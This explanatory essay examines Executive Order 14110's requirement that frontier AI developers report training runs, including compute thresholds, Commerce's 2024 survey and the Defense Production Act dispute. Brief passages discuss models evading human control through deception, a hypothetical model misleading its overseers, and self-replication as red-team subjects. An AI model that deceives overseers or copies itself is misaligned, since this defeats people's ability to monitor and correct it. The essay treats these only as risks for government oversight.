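# Executive Order 14110's Reporting Requirement for Frontier AI Training Runs

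## What is a frontier training run, and why would a government ask to be told of one?

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the United States had a policy of requiring developers of the largest artificial intelligence models to tell the federal government about the computations that produce them. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies on any "ongoing or planned activities" related to training certain powerful models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence, to compel answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, sent developers a compulsory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January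 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025).

Officials would have learned from such reports that a company had begun a large computation or planned to. It is less clear whether they would also have learned that the company had abandoned one. That depends partly on what a training run is and how one can end.

### The stages of training

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as an iterative process in which a computer exposes the model to a large amount of data and the parameters change in response. A training run is one such computation, and a frontier training run is one meant to produce a model at or near the limit of what current AI can do. The Federal Register notice of BIS's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements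 for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), defines a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power".

Training a language model normally starts with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from its first GPT model to GPT-4 came from doing about a million times more pretraining.

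The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data to shape how it behaves. In one form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever earned a good score. The score can come from human judgements of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) credits this phase with many of the abilities that now matter most, including extended reasoning and tool use in long tasks.

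The later stages of training used to take little compute compared with pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. That share may grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a mathematical law to both stages and concludes that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with total compute, though this is extrapolated from the fitted law, not measured in runs at that scale.

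Training happens in stages, which makes it harder to tell whether a run has stopped. A developer can finish pretraining, dislike the results, and never begin fine-tuning, or it can fine-tune the same pretrained model several times and keep one version. BIS counted both pretraining and fine-tuning as training, so "the run" might mean one stage or the whole sequence.

A frontier training run is a large industrial project. Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. Companies plan runs of this size well in advance, so a government could hope to hear of one before it started.

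### Operations as a measure

The size of a training run is the number of operations it takes, where an operation is a single arithmetic step by a chip, such as one addition or one multiplication. The order's reporting threshold for most models was 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), whether integer operations, on whole numbers, or floating-point operations, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Chips spend much of their time multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and BIS specified that this combined step counts as two operations. Counting it as one would roughly halve the total for the same work.

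Total operations are different from speed, which is operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so reaching 10^26 in a week would take about 530,000 of them. In practice, chips fall well short of their top speed because they wait for data and for one another. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that a newer chip, the Nvidia H800, achieves 15 to 35% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second during pretraining. At those rates, a cluster of 100,000 H800s would cross the order's threshold in about 33 to 78 days.

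A government that worries about what a model can do has reason to count the operations used to train it, because more operations tend to produce a more able model. This reasoning rests on the scaling laws, empirical regularities that researchers had documented by 2020. As a run uses more operations, the model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) falls in a regular way, and models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More able models are in turn more useful to someone who wants to misuse them. Heim and Koessler lay out this reasoning, concede that every step is imperfect, and call the number of operations a very crude proxy for risk.

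Heim and Koessler still defend counting operations, on practical grounds. A company can calculate the number from the model's design and the quantity of data before training begins, and has good reason to, since it must reserve tens of thousands of chips. It cannot easily reduce the number to avoid a rule without weakening the model. The firms that rent out computing capacity can check the figure without seeing the model or the data. The threshold also spares small developers, because 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million by Heim and Koessler's estimate, which they admit rests on an optimistic assumption about rental prices. Tests of a model's abilities would be a better guide to danger, but they cannot be run before the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend the count as an initial filter for deciding which companies to question, but consider it a poor basis for deciding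 what those companies must then do.

That argument dates from May 2024, and the proxy has since weakened. GPT-5 very likely took fewer operations to train than GPT-4.5 and still beat it at coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new reinforcement-learning techniques, which appeared around September 2024, let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train afterwards could be matched for $20 million and $2 million. A newer and better model can therefore rank below an older one on the measure the government chose. This does not show that size has stopped mattering, since Epoch AI expected the growth in operations to resume once OpenAI had learned to apply the methods at larger scale.

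Another difficulty is that a model's abilities no longer depend on training alone. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times, neither of which adds training operations. He judges the claim that training operations determine ability to be false at the frontier, but still regards thresholds as a useful pre-screen, much as Heim and Koessler do. This limitation is tolerable for the order's purpose, because a trigger that companies can compute and agree on matters more for a notice to the government than a precise forecast of danger.

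### How a run can end

In the familiar case, the developer finishes training the model, tests it, names it, and releases it by selling access or publishing the weights.

A training run is paused if the developer stops it but plans to continue, perhaps after fixing a fault or adding safeguards, and abandoned if the developer stops it before completion with no plan to resume. The two look the same from outside when computation stops, because they differ only in what the company intends, and that can change. A paused run that is never resumed becomes abandoned without any event to mark the date.

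A shelved model is one that a developer finished training and then decided not to release. Its weights are complete, so staff can still use it inside the company, a thief can steal it, and the company can later decide to release it. A government worried about dangerous abilities would have more reason to care about a shelved model than about a run abandoned in its second week, although the public hears about neither.

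Outsiders normally see only releases, for the plain reason that a release is the one ending a company has to announce in order to profit from it. The rest are commercially sensitive, and some are embarrassing. How much lies out of sight is hard to say, but Denain and Wu offer a rough idea of the space in which it could lie. They compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their published models:

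| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77 to 90% paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and training models that were never released. That share is not a measure of failure, because most experiments are small, many exist only to prepare for the large run, and the figures count dollars, which buy fewer useful operations in research than in a final run. This accounting defines a "final run" as one that produced a released model, so a frontier run that a company abandoned after three months would be counted with the experiments, and outsiders could not identify it. Even these totals are available only by luck. The two Chinese firms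 disclosed their spending because they were listing shares in Hong Kong, and the OpenAI figure comes from press reports.

A release can also obscure what the developer set out to do. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at the model OpenAI had meant to call GPT-5. If so, a run that fell short of its goal appears in the public record as an ordinary product.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that anyone with satellite images and data on the power grid can track data centres of frontier scale. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 drew partly on satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Arizona. But an image of a working cooling plant cannot show whether the chips are still on the same training run, have started another, or are answering customers' questions, so a government that wants to know how a run ended has to ask the company. *Hardware-Level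 Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the American, European and British approaches and finds that all of them depend on figures the companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking that a company has disclosed its runs.

### What early notice was for

In its Federal Register notice, BIS tied all its reasons for asking to the industries that supply the military, because it was using a defence statute. It expected makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software to build dual-use foundation models into their products. (The order uses this term for large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.) The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were developing such models, planned to, or owned the hardware to do it, so that it could decide whether to stimulate the work. BIS's press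 release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), also emphasises "defense-relevant capabilities".

The notice also covers what the models might do in the wrong hands. BIS wanted the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. The subjects it named were help for non-state groups seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself. BIS also asked about cybersecurity, since a hostile state that steals a model's weights gets its abilities without paying for the training.

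Notice of a planned run also gives a government time to prepare, because it comes months before testing could reveal a danger in the finished model. BIS proposed to ask companies about their plans for the following six months, which is longer than the upper estimate for how long GPT-4.5 took to train. In that time, officials could arrange defences or check whether the developer had secured its systems before there was anything worth stealing. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, notes that the reports would also alert the government to activities it might want to restrict from export.

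BIS estimated that reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, which is a small burden for companies of this size. But it also described the information as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A central file of every frontier developer's plans would be a valuable target for spies.

All of these purposes depend on the planned model being finished, so early notice loses much of its value if the government isn't told when a run stops. Officials measuring the industry's capacity would overestimate it. Officials preparing defences would prepare for a threat that had receded or, if the company had stopped because the model alarmed its own staff, would miss an especially useful warning.

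### Chronology

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the order, which gives the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the reporting duty.
- 26 January 2024: BIS sends its compulsory survey to companies it has identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models.
- 11 September 2024: the draft rule for quarterly reports appears in the Federal Register, two days after BIS announced it.
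- 11 October 2024: the period for public comments closes.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the order. BIS has not issued a final rule.

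## What did the order require, and what did Commerce collect in 2024?

The reporting duty takes up little more than a page of Executive Order 14110, formally titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Section 4.2(a) sets out who had to report and on what, and section 4.2(b) sets the model or computing cluster size at which the duty began. Both instruct the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the duty. Developers therefore did not have to report anything on the day Biden signed the order, and what they had to report later depended on how Commerce carried out the instructions.

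### Who had to report, and on what

The duty covered any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. The word "potential" extended the duty to models that did not exist yet. None of the order's 33 definitions covers intent. A company that has announced plans for a very large model has clearly demonstrated intent, but one that has quietly reserved the chips might argue that it has not. Commerce avoided the question in 2024 by choosing which companies to survey, so it could question only companies it already knew about or suspected.

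These companies had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about:

- any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing such models, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who possessed the weights of any such model, and how they protected them;
- how any finished model had performed in red-team testing, and what the company had done to improve its safety.

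Only the first of these items bears directly on training runs. It covers even runs that a company has planned but not started, but the order does not list the details a company should give, such as a start date, an expected number of operations, or the date on which the computation stopped. Commerce had to work those out when it wrote its questions.

The testing item depended on guidelines for red-team tests, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, had until 26 July 2024 to write. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on the four dangers that BIS later repeated in its notice, from biological weapons to self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had run none had no results to report. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense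 Production Act*, reported that companies had committed to a set of categories for the tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard. Without one, officials would have struggled to compare developers' results.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before companies released them, but section 4.2(a) does not tie the reports to a release date or let Commerce stop a launch. A company could report a bad test result and release the model the same day. According to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, industry groups still objected that a government review process would slow innovation, though that objection fits a licensing scheme better than section 4.2.

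Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had a separate duty to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, even if it trained no models there. A firm that built a data centre only to rent it out would have reported under this duty alone. The cluster duty did not explicitly cover plans, although a cluster under construction would presumably count as one that its owner was developing.

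Section 4.2(c) covered foreign developers who rent American computers. It directed Commerce to propose regulations under which the cloud provider, instead of the developer, would have to report the training run. Commerce had a proposal ready by the end of January 2024. The section used the same figure of 10^26 operations but relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

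### Which models counted

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, "generally uses self-supervision" (learning by predicting parts of the data from other parts, without needing human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

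Many large language models have the first four properties, so in practice the fifth determines whether a model qualifies. The order gives three examples of dangerous tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

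The last example is unusual for a document based on a defence-production statute. The first two concern people who use a model as a tool, but the third also covers deception by the model itself, because its wording does not specify who evades human control.

The testing requirement did not match this definition. Until NIST produced its guidance, companies had to report test results on four subjects, which did not include deception or chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The subject closest to deception was self-replication. A company whose own tests had found a model misleading its overseers could arguably have left that result out in early 2024 and still complied with the order's wording.

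A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards meant to stop users from using its dangerous abilities, so a developer could not escape the duty by training its model to refuse requests for help with weapons. This makes sense for a policy that was also concerned with theft, because someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away.

Nobody can apply this definition to a model that a company is still only planning, so section 4.2(b) used numbers instead.

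### The interim thresholds

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences. It also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, if its machines were in a single data centre and connected, directly or through one another, by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. Because BIS never finished its rule, these interim thresholds lasted as long as the order did.

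The figures for models and clusters fit together. A cluster that runs at exactly 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

and since a day has 86,400 seconds, that is about 11.6 days. No real cluster keeps up its theoretical maximum for that long, and the order supplies no figure for realistic use. The table therefore borrows Denain and Wu's assumption of 15 to 35% of peak and applies it to a cluster that just meets the order's test and to one half that size, with a 50% rate for comparison.

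| Share of peak speed achieved | Time to 10^26 operations, cluster at the threshold | Time to 10^26 operations, cluster half that size | Time to 10^23 operations, cluster at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.6 days | 23.1 days | 17 minutes |
| 50% | 23.1 days | 46.3 days | 33 minutes |
| 35% | 33.1 days | 66.1 days | 48 minutes |
| 15% | 77.2 days | 154.3 days | 1 hour 51 minutes |

Even at a slow pace, a company with the smallest reportable cluster could have completed the smallest reportable training run within the 90 days the order gave Commerce to put the reporting requirement in place.

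A cluster half that size did not have to be reported, yet it could produce a reportable model in two to five months. This was a realistic case, because even at the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's cluster would have fallen just short of the test of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H800 or H100 chips, which have the same peak speed, if it is measured on 16-bit numbers. The chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the order does not specify which to assume, so an owner who used the faster figure would have met the test with about half as many chips. A company that spread a run across several data centres could also have stayed below the cluster test at every site, although it would still have had to report the model.

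The duty to report clusters gave no useful warning of models above the biological threshold, because a cluster large enough to be reportable passes 10^23 operations within a couple of hours. A thousand H800s would take three to eight days at Denain and Wu's rates. Many more organisations can afford a thousand chips for a week than a frontier run, so applying this threshold strictly would have brought in a different set of developers, probably including some research groups.

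The biological threshold also fits poorly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences was not obviously trained on "broad data", and it may not apply across a wide range of contexts. A developer could have met the numerical threshold and still argued that its model fell outside the definition. BIS did not resolve the problem in its September 2024 Federal Register notice, which left biological models to a separate survey.

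The interim test covers any model that "was trained" using more than 10^26 operations, while section 4.2(a) covers activities that are "ongoing or planned". The sensible reading is that a company had to report once it intended to pass the threshold, and BIS evidently read it that way, because it surveyed companies that were only planning such models. Read literally, though, the test would cover only models that had already passed the threshold, and the duty to report plans would have nothing to apply to. A company that had stopped a run at half the threshold could have used that wording to argue that it had no model to report.

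Few companies, perhaps none, had trained a model of this size when the reporting requirement took effect. In September 2024 BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology firms, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The model threshold was therefore set for the next generation of models, which suits a system of early notice. In 2024 the most useful answers would have been about companies' plans, because they had little finished work above the threshold to describe.

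### The survey of 26 January 2024

BIS sent its survey two days before the deadline under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President compel information from companies. BIS had experience with such work, having conducted more than 60 studies of industrial sectors since 1986, according to a letter it sent to recipients of an earlier, unrelated survey. The new survey was mandatory for the current and would-be model developers that BIS had identified. In its press release that September, BIS called it a "pilot survey", although the White House had presented it as a working system.

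Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, described the survey at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford University on the day it went out. She said that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety data for review, according to a tracker of the order's implementation run by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Taken literally, her description was broader than the order because it included no threshold, but it omitted companies' training plans, the most valuable item for early notice.

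Law firms tried to work out the details for their clients. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) lists the amount of computing power used, the ownership of the data fed to the model, and details of safety testing as information companies must report. The order covers the ownership of model weights but not of training data, so either someone confused the two in retelling the speech or BIS had gone beyond the order. Officials publicly described the questions only in general terms, so their remarks do not settle the point.

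On 29 January the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. It said that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" vital information, especially safety test results, and must also report large computing clusters. BIS had sent the survey only three days earlier, on Friday 26 January. "Completed" can only have meant that Commerce had sent its questions, which was all the order required it to do within 90 days.

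Researchers at Stanford were more cautious. Their tracker listed the reporting duty as "implemented" according to the White House but "in progress" according to what outsiders could verify. They chose "in progress" because Commerce had released few details and had not named the companies that had to comply, and because full implementation would require it to keep collecting and evaluating information despite resistance from companies, lobbyists and members of Congress. They found no further conclusive evidence up to 31 May 2024. They last updated the tracker's status column in June 2024 and closed the tracker after Trump revoked the order.

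The Stanford researchers were right to hold back, because the order required information "on an ongoing basis" and a single survey does not obviously provide that. BIS's draft rule also supports their caution, since it would have required companies that had completed the survey to report "any additions, updates, or changes" since then. BIS would have had less need of that provision if the survey had already required companies to keep their answers current.

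The duty on cluster owners is even harder to trace. Stanford HAI noted that Raimondo did not explicitly mention clusters in her January remarks. BIS described the survey's recipients as model developers, although the order also covered organisations that owned a large cluster but trained nothing on it. A cloud company that also developed models would have received the survey, but a firm that only rented out machines probably did not. If so, the survey covered only part of the duty in section 4.2(a)(ii), and the government could not have used the answers to check a developer's account against that of the company whose cluster it rented.

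### What officials disclosed of the answers

Commerce does not appear to have published any results from the survey, even as totals. The public knows only the broad subjects of the companies' answers. *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), a press release from late October, listed the reporting duty among the department's achievements. It stated that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed. It gave no names, no number of companies or runs, and no findings from the tests.

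The statement confirms that companies had reported plans, so at least once the federal government held a compulsory record of frontier runs that developers intended to carry out. But nothing in the statement suggests that BIS later asked whether those runs had gone ahead.

It is unclear which models the red-team results covered. A month earlier, BIS had written that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the reported results must therefore have concerned models below the threshold, unless they came from the very few above it or from models not yet seen outside the companies. If the results did concern smaller models, either BIS had asked for more than the interim thresholds required or the companies had volunteered them.

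BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies is also odd, because the agency had sent a compulsory survey eight months earlier and one would expect it to know by then whether the number was zero. BIS may have kept the range wide on purpose, since an exact count in so small a field would have helped outsiders guess the names, or the survey may have left it unsure. To show how high the threshold was, BIS cited a public April 2024 analysis of large models by Epoch AI and used nothing from the survey responses.

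Congress did not learn much more in public. At a June 2024 hearing on Commerce's budget, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, questioned Raimondo about the reporting duty. He asked why a law meant for wartime supply chains applied to AI companies, and she replied that modern defence includes AI, semiconductors, data centres and drones. This account comes from a partial transcript in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), published by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that opposed the policy. The quoted exchange covers only legal authority and includes no question about what the companies had reported.

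From the start, Commerce withheld the names of the companies that had to comply. A spokesperson declined to give them to Axios in January 2024. This matched BIS's usual practice, since its letter for the earlier survey had promised that even a company's participation would be confidential and exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. In July 2024, Holmes (2024, *AI disclosures*) filed such a request for everything that companies had submitted under section 4.2. He named Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and asked for the filings of any others. His list is a reasonable guess at who received the survey, but Commerce never confirmed it. The reply came from NIST, although BIS had run the survey, and the covering message does not indicate whether NIST released anything.

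## What legal power made reporting compulsory, and was it properly used?

Companies had to answer BIS's survey because of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. A president generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, and Congress had passed none on training runs. Every part of the reporting duty therefore had to fit the wording of the Act, which Congress had written for other purposes.

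### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives the President powers to ensure that American industry can supply what national defence needs. It originally had seven titles, but according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only three in 1953 and let the others expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Title I lets the President make companies fill defence orders ahead of other work. Title III lets him expand production with loans, loan guarantees and subsidies. Title VII contains general provisions, including section 705, which lets him demand information.

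How far these powers reach depends on the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has widened several times. According to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a Mercatus Center policy brief, the term covered military and atomic energy operations in 1950. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

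Presidents have stretched the Act even further. Trump used it in 2020 to keep meat-processing plants open, and Biden used it in 2022 to speed up the production of baby formula. Mehra, then a law student at Yale, considers both uses unlawful. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. Some of the criticism of Biden's AI order is therefore aimed at a practice that began long before it.

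### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act authorizes the President, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to obtain information from "any person". He can require reports, make a company keep records, inspect its books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act, or the regulations and orders issued under it.

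In 2003 Congress added a sentence stating that the power includes obtaining information for studies of the US industrial base's ability to support the national defence. BIS already conducted such studies, so Congress was endorsing an existing practice.

Section 705 also requires the President to issue regulations that guard against careless use of the power. Someone with the proper authority must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins, and the government must make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. The second condition became harder for BIS to meet after January 2024, because its own survey had given it some of the data. In the draft rule, BIS sensibly excused companies from reporting the same activity again.

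President Obama's Executive Order 13603 of March 2012 delegated this presidential power to the Commerce Department, which then delegated it to BIS. Biden's order instructed Commerce to use the existing power on AI developers, and Trump's revocation withdrew that instruction.

### The penalties for refusing

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Under section 706, the government can also seek an injunction against anyone who breaks the Act or is about to.

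Wilfully failing to comply with section 705, or a rule under it, is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. In 1992 Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000, and it has not changed since. A training run at the reporting threshold would cost roughly $70 million, 7,000 times the maximum fine. The serious threats to a frontier developer were therefore a court order and prison for its executives.

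Because the order left "intent" undefined, a company that honestly believed its plans fell short of intent could probably have argued in its defence that it had not acted "willfully". A company that refused to answer would not have had that defence, and the order's revocation would not necessarily have prevented its prosecution, because section 706 preserves prosecutions for offences committed before an order or rule ends.

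The Paperwork Reduction Act bars penalties for ignoring a government questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that clears such forms. BIS planned to collect the quarterly reports under the number it already used for its industry surveys. This avoided a gap in enforcement and committed BIS to the position that the reports were the same kind of exercise as those surveys.

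### BIS's argument

In its Federal Register notice, BIS had to explain how information about AI models would help the government administer the Defense Production Act. It expected military suppliers to build dual-use foundation models into their products, and it noted that foreign governments and industries were working on the same thing. The Act links the competitiveness of industry to its ability to support national defence. BIS therefore argued that knowing who was building the models would help the government carry out the Act.

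BIS then argued that the government needed more than a count of companies, because suppliers also needed models they could depend on. A product built on an unpredictable model could cause accidents, and the military could not use it where the margin for error was small. Officials therefore needed to know how developers trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they had tested them. BIS asked about cybersecurity because hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model.

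The last part of BIS's argument concerned models in enemy hands. BIS wanted red-team results so that the government could decide whether to invest in industries able to counter a threat such as a biological weapon. It concluded that all this required "an ongoing assessment of the AI industry", a phrase that echoes the sentence on industry studies.

The argument is coherent but relies heavily on prediction. BIS supported its account of current military use largely with companies' own web pages, including one about Shield AI's test flights of an AI-piloted jet. These examples concern AI in general, and BIS wrote only that dual-use foundation models "could" improve such products. By its own account, almost no model in use had passed the threshold. The reliance on prediction is a weakness if the Act is only for present emergencies. It matters much less if the Act is also for preparation, and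 one of the provisions Mehra quotes is about having technology available for defence needs in peacetime.

### Did the reports serve national defence?

Mehra accepts that section 705 is broad enough to give the President significant discretion over reporting by AI developers. But she argues that he can use it only to administer the Act, whose purpose is to secure goods and services for national defence. Earlier presidents used the Act for tangible needs such as minerals, vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, since the market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden signed the order. She suspects that the government wanted the information mainly to prepare future regulation.

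Mehra takes her legal test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an order that President Clinton had issued under the Procurement Act. That statute also gave the President broad discretion, but the court required a clear connection, or "nexus", between his order and the statute's purposes. Mehra argues that Biden's order fails this test because it rests on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias.

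Much of Mehra's evidence, however, comes from statements about general AI policy. She quotes passages on labelling AI-generated content, discrimination and worker displacement, but none of the three items that companies had to report under section 4.2(a) concerns those subjects. BIS's case for the rule is entirely about military suppliers. The closest it comes to her complaint is the definition of red-team testing, which mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as one kind of flaw. A court applying *Reich* would have had a detailed defence rationale to consider, which Mehra does not address in her brief.

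Her point about shortages is also weaker than it looks. Section 705 does not require a shortage before the government can ask questions, and if the government had to prove one first, it could hardly use an industry study to find out whether one was coming.

Mehra thinks courts would probably let Trump require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She also suggests using the Act to make developers evaluate their models and train them to counter hostile use, which is more intrusive than asking for a report. If the Act can support that, she objects mainly to Biden's reasons for demanding information rather than to the demand itself.

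### Is a standing duty an industry study?

The sentence on industry studies gives critics a better textual argument. A study normally addresses a question and then ends, but the draft rule had no end date, and a company that fell below the thresholds would have had to keep filing for seven more quarters. Section 705 also refers to "the investigation, inspection, or inquiry to be made", which suggests a limited exercise whose scope officials set beforehand. BIS's usual surveys fit that description. BIS conducts them at the request of the Defense Department and other agencies, and most cover subjects like employment, supply chains and finances. On this view, the January 2024 survey was lawful, but the quarterly rule would have used the power to conduct studies to supervise an industry permanently.

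But the sentence on studies only states what the power "includes", so it does not limit the power to studies. The general power lets the President require reports and record-keeping "by regulation", and those words suit a recurring duty at least as well as a single questionnaire. Repeated reporting also has a practical purpose, because a list of planned training runs goes out of date within months.

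The text therefore seems to permit quarterly reports as long as they continue to serve the Act. BIS could have met that condition by using them to decide, for instance, whether developers needed Title III support. If BIS had filed the reports without using them, the objection would have grown stronger every quarter.

### Are safety tests a measure of industrial capacity?

Critics have a stronger case on red-team results. The "capabilities" of an industrial base most naturally mean what it can make, how much, and how quickly. A test of whether a model helps amateurs make a pathogen measures a danger the product creates. If that counts as industrial capacity, the government could use section 705 to demand safety data on almost any hazardous product by arguing that the defence industry might one day have to respond to its misuse.

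BIS's answer is convincing for reliability and cybersecurity. A factory that makes defective shells has less capacity than its output suggests, and so does a developer whose models fail unpredictably or are easy to sabotage. The answer is less convincing for biological weapons, where BIS had to add an argument about investment in countermeasures.

BIS left out statutory language that would have helped its case. Its notice quotes only the first sentence of the Act's definition of national defence, which lists military production, homeland security and similar programmes. The next sentence, which Mehra quotes in full, adds emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Preparing for a biological attack or a major cyberattack fits those words far more easily than it fits military production. BIS would still have had to explain why the test results helped it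 assess industry's ability to respond.

The most doubtful requirement in the draft rule was to report any other information on activities or risks that "present concerns to U.S. national security". That category has no obvious connection to production, and BIS offered no separate argument for it. The requirement to report training plans is much easier to defend, because assessing an industry normally includes finding out what companies intend to build.

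### Did Congress have to decide?

Representative Obernolte's challenge to Raimondo in June 2024 raised a question about Congress's role as well as the Act's wording. Mehra addresses Congress's role through the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under the doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency a power of extraordinary economic or political significance unless it did so clearly. Mehra counts more than 120 AI bills introduced in Congress, of which only a handful passed, most of them parts of larger laws that promoted research. In 2024, legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills and enacted 80. She takes this as a sign that the subject was politically important and that Congress had yet to settle it.

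The economic half of the argument is weak. Mehra concedes that she has no dollar figures, and the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimates would cost the whole industry $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. That estimate may well be too low, since it gives each of 15 companies only about 83 hours a quarter to answer detailed questions about security and testing. But even ten times that cost would be small beside the cost of a single frontier run. Mehra adds that compliance could delay products, but any delay would have come from the paperwork, because the duty gave Commerce no power to hold up a launch.

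The political half is stronger, because the duty was the most direct federal demand on frontier developers at the time, and Biden advertised his order as sweeping. But the duty only required companies to supply information, and Congress had expressly granted the power to require that. Mehra also cites the 1952 *Youngstown* case, in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, to show that courts do not simply accept a president's view of his own powers. That is true, but Truman had no statute authorising the seizure, while Biden could point to one that mentions reports.

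### Whether a court ever ruled

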